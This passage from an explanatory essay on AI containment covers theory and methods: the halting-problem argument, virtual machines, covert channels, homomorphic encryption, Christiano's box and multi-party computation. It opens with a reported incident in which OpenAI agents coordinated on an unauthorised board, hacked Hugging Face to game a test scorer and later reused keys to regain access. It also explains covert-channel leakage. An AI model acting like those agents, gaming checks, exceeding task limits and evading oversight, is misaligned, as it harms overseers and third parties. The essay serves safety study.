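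OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate independently. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI tools. They say these tools are often unreliable, which makes the totals approximate.

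The agents don't seem to have been trying to escape. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. The incident is therefore poor evidence about whether an AI would try to copy itself, but much better evidence that agents can work together for days, get into well-defended systems and ignore the limits of their task.

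The models ran on OpenAI's computers while they did this. At Hugging Face, the attack used small programs that carried out the agents' instructions, and OpenAI's account is consistent with the weights never having moved. If they didn't move, the models stayed confined to OpenAI's machines even though containment failed.

A limit on outgoing data would have made little difference to the attack, because instructions are tiny compared with weights. One private file the agents took was 731 megabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3, and would take less than two hours to send even with a limit of 1 megabit a second.

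The agents could reach the internet for about 12 days before OpenAI cut off the route they were using, and a thief might have as long. In that time, someone with access to a 1.42-terabyte model could send out all of it at 11 megabits a second, or less than a tenth of it at 1 megabit a second. After the incident, OpenAI restricted outgoing connections from its research systems and added alarms for unusual volumes of data, among other changes.

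Confinement still let OpenAI switch the agents off, which was a large benefit. It stopped the tests on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that drove the attack. It couldn't have stopped copies on a stranger's computers. But a developer also has to recognise when to switch agents off. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to agents in an earlier run of the same test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

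Switching off agents doesn't erase what they leave behind, either. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code from the earlier attack in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access. They didn't need the earlier agents' weights, only a few files of saved work, which are far easier to copy than a model and much harder to recognise as dangerous.

The scale of the attack depended on computing power. OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its public products allow, and found that agents with more reasoning tokens were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI hasn't published the internal model's size, but Kimi K3 can be used to estimate roughly what a similar group would need elsewhere. Running 1,200 agents at 50 tokens a second each would take about 38 data-centre graphics processors, which would fit in five servers. The same work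 would take 100,000 laptops running at 0.6 tokens a second, each with its own copy of the weights.

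## Does the theory of computation rule out containment?

The theory of computation rules out one safeguard, a program that can decide for every other program whether running it would cause harm. Developers can still prove particular programs safe, block whatever they can't verify, or cut a machine off from anything it could damage. Turing emulability can also help with containment, because an AI that can run on any computer can run inside a simulated one that its operators control.

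### The halting problem

A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 soon stops. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes stops only if such a number exists, and mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to determine whether one does.

No single method can solve the halting problem, that is, tell for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop. Turing's 1936 paper contains the essential argument, and the usual modern version is short:

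1. Suppose someone has written a program called Halts that always gives the right answer.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program as its input. Contrary uses Halts to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text. If Halts answers "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Halts answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
3. Give Contrary its own text. If Halts answers that Contrary stops, it runs forever. If Halts answers that it runs forever, it stops.

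Halts is wrong about Contrary either way, and the same construction defeats any other program that someone might propose.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the halting problem to argue that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, is impossible. They describe the AI as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that works out whether running R on D will harm people. The proof that no such procedure exists goes as follows:

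1. Suppose Harm always finishes and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation and then carries out an instruction that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T stops.
4. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. If the answer is "harmful", T stops on I. If the answer is "harmless", T runs forever.
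5. This works for every T and I, so Harm solves the halting problem. Since nothing can solve it, Harm can't exist.

Suppose T searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. To classify the program, Harm would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, a question in number theory that has been open for centuries. The proof doesn't require anyone to run HaltHarm.

The core of the argument goes back to Henry Gordon Rice's work in 1953, according to *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity. Rice proved that no general procedure can tell whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to intelligence, and conclude that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligent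 machine has arrived.

### From every program to one AI

The theorem is about a checker for all programs, but a developer usually wants to know about one AI. To apply the theorem to a single AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can simulate a universal machine, that its inputs can include any program, and that at least one of its instructions harms people. Such an AI could run any program, including HaltHarm, so predicting what it does on every input would be as hard as the halting problem.

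This reasoning holds for a machine that runs whatever program it receives. The Python interpreter is one fixed program, yet nobody can write a checker that predicts, for every Python program, whether it will delete a file. Many AI agents can also run any Python program.

But an AI that can run any program may still refuse to run some. Suppose an AI can simulate every Turing machine and has a harmful instruction that it uses only when its input begins with the letter H. This AI satisfies the assumption as stated, yet anyone can predict whether it will do harm by reading the first letter of its input. The conclusion needs the stronger assumption that the AI would carry out every program like HaltHarm, including the harmful last step.

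CSER similarly objects that engineers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines, and that a very intelligent system would have little reason to execute them. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's 1948 remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER replies that people who could work through any program still choose what to work on for a reason, which makes them hard to predict but not unpredictable in principle.

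### Proofs about particular programs

Whether one program does harm on one input has a definite answer, and the theorem does not prevent someone from finding it. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It also compares the theorem to a limit in mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this point about halting, writing that the result means "not every program" is predictable, rather than that no program is.

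Engineers use formal verification to prove that a program meets an exact specification. A well-known success is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Alfonseca and colleagues think such methods would be useless for a superintelligence, because it would be written in a Turing-complete language, have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input.

C is Turing-complete too, so the language isn't the obstacle. The other two points are more serious. To prove that an AI will never harm people, someone would need an exact definition of harm and a mathematical description of the world that covered every way the AI could cause it. A large neural network is also much harder to reason about than code written to be verified. These difficulties would remain even if the halting problem were solvable. CSER also warns that complex programs can have consequences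 that nobody foresees in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

The 2021 paper defines containment so that the control strategy must allow everything harmless. Without that requirement, the theorem does not apply. A checker that blocks every program never lets a harmful one through, and a more useful checker allows only the programs it can prove safe.

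The Linux operating system already has a checker of this kind. Users can load small programs into its core, but only if a verifier can establish that they will finish and won't touch memory they shouldn't. The verifier rejects some harmless programs because it can't establish this, so programmers have to rewrite them. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed chips would similarly refuse to run any program that came without a proof.

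Some harmless programs will never pass, however good the checker is. If every program that runs forever had a proof that it does, anyone could solve the halting problem by running a program while searching through all possible proofs, until the program stopped or a proof turned up. The halting problem has no solution, so some programs run forever without any proof that they do. A HaltHarm program built from one of these never reaches its harmful instruction, but the checker rejects it anyway.

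The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind the paper, on a different problem. A containment algorithm might halt its own operations, he says, and people wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. The operators can avoid this by setting a deadline and keeping the AI off if the algorithm hasn't approved it within, say, an hour.

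Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss approximate checkers, which they say would at best have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), lacks that passage and argues that containment is impossible, where the published version says "total containment". The theorem doesn't determine whether a checker's errors are approvals of harmful programs or rejections of harmless ones. A checker that rejects all doubtful cases makes errors only on harmless programs, but it might reject every version of a large neural network worth using.

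### Machines with limited memory or time

The proof that the halting problem has no solution assumes unlimited memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states. If it receives no input and is ever in the same state twice, it will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore emulate it for 2^n steps, and if the machine hasn't stopped by then, it never will. The same method shows whether the machine ever reaches a harmful instruction. If the machine receives input, the checker has to follow every possible input from every state, which is still a finite search.

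In practice, this is far too slow. Ten bits allow only 1,024 states, but 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A laptop's memory holds billions of bits.

A time limit helps more. If the operators will switch an AI off after a million steps, a checker can first emulate those steps and observe the result, but only for inputs available in advance. If the AI receives one new bit at each step, there are 2^1,000,000 possible input sequences, too many to emulate one by one.

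Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that an undecidable problem may be decidable for machines of a fixed size, but say that the method for deciding it must become more complex without limit as the machines grow. Their example is the busy beaver, the Turing machine with a given number of states that prints the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, the best five-state machine known stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had proved whether about 40 others of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the best machine known was the five-state busy beaver.

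Results on the busy beaver problem support both sides. A six-state machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before it stops, so even a tiny program can outlast any practical test. But people have determined whether each five-state machine halts by finding proofs for particular machines, even though no general method exists for deciding whether a machine halts.

### Barriers that don't need to predict

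Unlike a checker, a physical barrier doesn't have to predict what a program will do. A computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever program is running on it. In terms of the proof, the barrier removes the harmful instruction that HaltHarm was supposed to carry out.

Alfonseca and colleagues don't claim that isolation is impossible, but they say that sealing an AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, could mean giving up its enormous potential benefits. They also report the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that even minimal communication with a superintelligence can't be guaranteed safe, and Roman Yampolskiy's suggestion of limiting the AI to yes-or-no answers. These concerns are about usefulness and human weakness, so they don't depend on the halting problem.

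Haider also concludes that complete control of an advanced AI is unattainable, citing incomputability and four other limits, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Haider defines complete control as full predictability of the AI's actions and total adherence to safety requirements. By that standard, an unpredictable AI in a sealed room is uncontrolled even if it can't affect anything outside, so the conclusion doesn't rule out containment.

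### Running an AI inside a virtual machine

An emulator stores the complete configuration of the machine it emulates as data. Its operators can pause an AI by not computing the next step, copy it by saving the data, and replay a run by starting from a saved copy with the same inputs. They can also withhold any input or output. For example, they could save an agent just before it finds a file of passwords, run 100 copies with slightly different instructions, and count how many misuse the passwords. The emulator also supplies whatever the AI reads about its hardware, which makes it hard for the AI to tell that it is in a test.

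Emulating every instruction is slow. In 1974 the computer scientists Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg described a faster arrangement, the virtual machine, which they defined as an efficient, isolated duplicate of a real machine. A control program called the monitor creates it and has to meet three conditions:

- **Equivalence:** programs behave as they would on the real machine, except for differences in timing and in how much memory is available.
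- **Efficiency:** the processor carries out all harmless instructions directly, without any help from the monitor.
- **Resource control:** a program can't use any memory or device that the monitor hasn't allocated to it, and the monitor can take back what it has allocated.

An ordinary emulator can meet the first and last conditions, but it is too slow to meet the efficiency condition.

Popek and Goldberg's monitor relies on a processor with two modes. The monitor runs in a mode that allows every instruction, and all other programs run in a restricted mode. Suppose the monitor gives a program 200 units of memory starting at position 1,000. When the program accesses its address 50, the processor uses position 1,050. If the program tries to access address 250, which is outside its memory, the processor suspends it and hands control to the monitor. This transfer is called a trap. A trap also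 occurs if the program tries to change its memory limits. The monitor can then imitate the instruction's effect inside the virtual machine, so the program continues as if the instruction had succeeded, or it can block the instruction.

Popek and Goldberg proved that a monitor is possible if every instruction that could change the memory limits or the mode, or whose effect depends on them, causes a trap in restricted mode. The PDP-10, a popular computer of the time, failed this test because one instruction switched to restricted mode without causing a trap. Popek and Goldberg also showed that a monitor that doesn't depend on exact timing can run inside another monitor's virtual machine.

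A monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, because it can wait until the program tries something and then intervene. But the monitor is also a program and can contain mistakes. In 2015 security researchers disclosed a flaw in the code that imitated a floppy-disk drive for several widely used virtual machines, which could have let a program inside the virtual machine take over the real computer. A virtual machine also can't contain an AI that has a permitted route to other computers. OpenAI's agents used such a route to get out of their sandboxes in July 2026.

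### Lampson's confinement problem

A program that can't break out of a virtual machine may still be able to send information out. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without letting it secretly pass the data to the program's owner. Confinement in this sense restricts where information can go, whereas machine confinement restricts where copies of an AI can run.

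Lampson listed ways the data could leak and sorted them into three categories. A program can write the data to storage, such as a file that its owner reads later. It can hide a message in a legitimate channel, such as the amount on the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, which he defined as one "not intended for information transfer at all".

The program's effect on the computer's speed is a covert channel. The program sends a 1 by running intensive calculations for a second and a 0 by doing nothing for a second. Another program on the same computer can read the message by timing its own work. Lampson noted that with suitable coding, any nonzero effect, however small, can carry the message reliably, although it may take a long time.

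How much a slow channel matters depends on what the program is sending. At one bit a second, Kimi K3's 1.42 terabytes of weights would take about 360,000 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes. If a thief already had a copy of the weights encrypted with that key, the key would be enough to unlock them.

The simplest solution is total isolation, in which the program can't call any other program. Lampson called this "quite impractical" because even ordinary operating system services can leak information. For example, many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. A program that can only read files can therefore still send a signal by opening and closing a file that its owner's program keeps trying to write to.

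He proposed that the customer should decide in advance what goes into each channel. The customer could set the bill, and the operating system could slow the program down or add pointless disk activity so that its workload always appeared the same. An option with less overhead is to limit how many bits a second a covert channel can carry and accept the remaining leak. Slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably. One possible method is to give each program a clock that depends only on its own activity, although people outside can still measure how long the program takes in real time.

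### Computing on encrypted data

Covert channels would carry nothing useful if the computer running a program had no information about what the program was doing. Encryption can achieve this if the computer can run the program without decrypting anything.

The neuron from earlier has inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of 1. Suppose a customer wants a server to compute the neuron's total without learning the inputs. The customer adds a secret number to each input, 50 to the first and 70 to the second, and sends 53 and 74. The server computes 2 × 53 − 74 + 1 = 33. The secret numbers contributed 2 × 50 − 70 = 30 to that result, so the customer subtracts 30 and gets the right total, 3.

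This trick can't handle the neuron's last step, replacing a negative total with zero, because the server can't check whether the hidden total is negative. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes "fully homomorphic" encryption, which Gentry first achieved in 2009. It removes this limit by letting a server both add and multiply encrypted bits without the key. These two operations are enough to build every logic gate, so the server can carry out any calculation and return an encrypted answer.

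The encryption hides each bit behind a small random error. Every operation makes the errors larger, and if they grow too large, the answer decrypts incorrectly. Gentry's solution, called bootstrapping, relies on decryption being a calculation like any other. The server receives an encrypted copy of the key and uses it to run the decryption procedure in encrypted form, which produces a new encryption of the same bit with a smaller error.

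A server that can't read the data also can't use it to choose between two steps, so it has to work through both sides of every choice, as Rojas's programs for the Z3 did. In a mixture-of-experts model, the server couldn't read which experts the router had picked, so it would have to run all of them. For Kimi K3, that means processing about 27 times as many weights per token.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

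Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed using homomorphic encryption to run an AI that nobody trusts. In his example, the operators want the AI to write a safe AI for them, and they have an automatic test for whether it has succeeded. The process has five steps:

1. The operators encrypt the AI's code and data, and keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run it.
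2. The computer runs the encrypted AI, which produces an encrypted output.
3. The operators delete the AI and run the test on the output, still in encrypted form. The result is one encrypted bit, pass or fail.
4. They decrypt only that bit. If it is "fail", they decrypt nothing else.
5. If it is "pass", they run the new AI in encrypted form and decrypt only the message it produces.

Christiano argues that running the encrypted AI can't have any detectable effect on the outside world. If it made the computer heat up in an unusual pattern, for example, someone could use the heat to distinguish the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The argument covers every covert channel, so nobody has to list them as Lampson did. The AI also couldn't exploit a flaw like the one in the floppy-disk code, because the computer never executes the AI's instructions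 directly.

The guarantee assumes that a mathematical problem is hard to solve, which nobody has proved. The key is also a weak point, because a computer that uses it gives off radiation, and Christiano thought a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from that radiation. The hardest part is testing whether an AI is safe, and no such test exists. One early commenter thought people were very unlikely to be able to verify an AI written by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano agreed that the test was the weak point, but thought verification would be easier if the AI supplied a proof.

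### How slow would the box be?

Researchers now run language models under homomorphic encryption, mainly to keep users' prompts private. Two systems published in 2026 show roughly how much computation this takes for Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights.

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system called Themis. Themis took about six minutes to process a 128-token prompt on a single Nvidia H100, which was 4.51 times faster than an earlier system that took 1,652 seconds. I estimate that the same chip would need roughly 10 milliseconds to read the weights and do the arithmetic without encryption, so encryption makes the model tens of thousands of times slower.

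The timings in *MOAI* (2026) for a one-token input add up to about 24 seconds of GPU time per layer, or about 13 minutes for all 32 layers. Multiplying by the three largest tables of weights takes three quarters of that time. At this rate, an encrypted 500-token reply would take about four and a half days. Kimi K3, a far larger model, takes 14 minutes to produce a reply of that length on a laptop without encryption.

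An AI in Christiano's box would probably be slower still. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) uses the usual arrangement, in which the server keeps the weights unencrypted and only the user's text is encrypted. Christiano's box has to encrypt the weights too, which takes far more memory. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a block of 32,768 encrypted numbers can take about 29 megabytes, over 400 times as much as the same numbers stored unencrypted at 16 bits each. At that rate, Llama 3 8B's weights would grow from 16 gigabytes to about 7 terabytes.

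Better software will reduce this overhead. For example, *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically works out how to divide an encrypted model between several graphics processors. *FHE can't save us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that encrypted models currently run 1,000 to 1,000,000 times slower, and that several breakthroughs might reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times. The post also argues that companies have little financial reason to accept even a tenfold slowdown, and that whoever held the keys to a superintelligence would have a dangerous amount of power. But its formula for the slowdown is too pessimistic, because it doubles with every further step in a calculation. With bootstrapping, computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which is why a 32-layer model can finish in minutes.

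### Splitting an AI between several computers

*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, a post from July 2026, suggests replacing homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s. The operator splits each number in the program into shares and sends them to different people, who process the shares on their computers without learning the number.

Suppose the secret number is 5. The operator picks a random line with height 5 at position 0, such as 5 + 2x, and gives three computers its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 as their shares, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two computers can combine their shares to find the line and the secret, but one share alone is consistent with every possible secret. To add a second secret, 4, shared with the line 4 + 3x as 7, 10 and 13, each computer adds its two shares. The sums are 14, 19 and 24, which lie on the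 line 9 + 5x, so the hidden total is 9. Multiplication works in a similar way but requires the computers to exchange messages.

If the shares come from a finite set of numbers, a single share reveals nothing, however much computing power its holder has. The method therefore doesn't rely on an unproven mathematical assumption. In a demonstration with Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, the method ran about three times slower than an ordinary program. That is weak evidence about its speed on a language model, which needs billions of multiplications per token.

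The disadvantage is that the three people have to stay honest and keep their computers apart. Any two of them, or a thief who broke into two of the computers, could combine the shares and rebuild the AI.

### Someone has to use the output

Cages, virtual machines and encryption all limit what leaves the machine. An AI whose output never reaches anyone is safe, but it is also useless.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a follow-up post from December 2010, compares an unfriendly AI to a brilliant, hostile genie in a bottle. The genie can speak only through a filter that its owner controls, so the owner has to find a filter that lets through help but not harm.

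Christiano suggested giving the AI problems that have only one correct answer, which a program can check before anyone sees it. If the AI has to find the two prime factors of 391, the filter multiplies its answers together and lets through only 17 and 23. The AI can then give the right answer or none. If the filter would accept any of 1,024 different answers, the AI's choice among them can carry a 10-bit message.

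Many of the most valuable answers are hard to check automatically. A new drug might pass every automatic test and still harm patients years later. Yampolskiy's yes-or-no answers carry only one bit each, but a false "yes" when asked whether the drug is safe could be enough to cause that harm.

If the output is a program, the operators again face the problem that HaltHarm illustrates, because no checker can judge every program correctly. They can require a proof before using the program, or run it in a virtual machine, but then someone must again decide what to let out.
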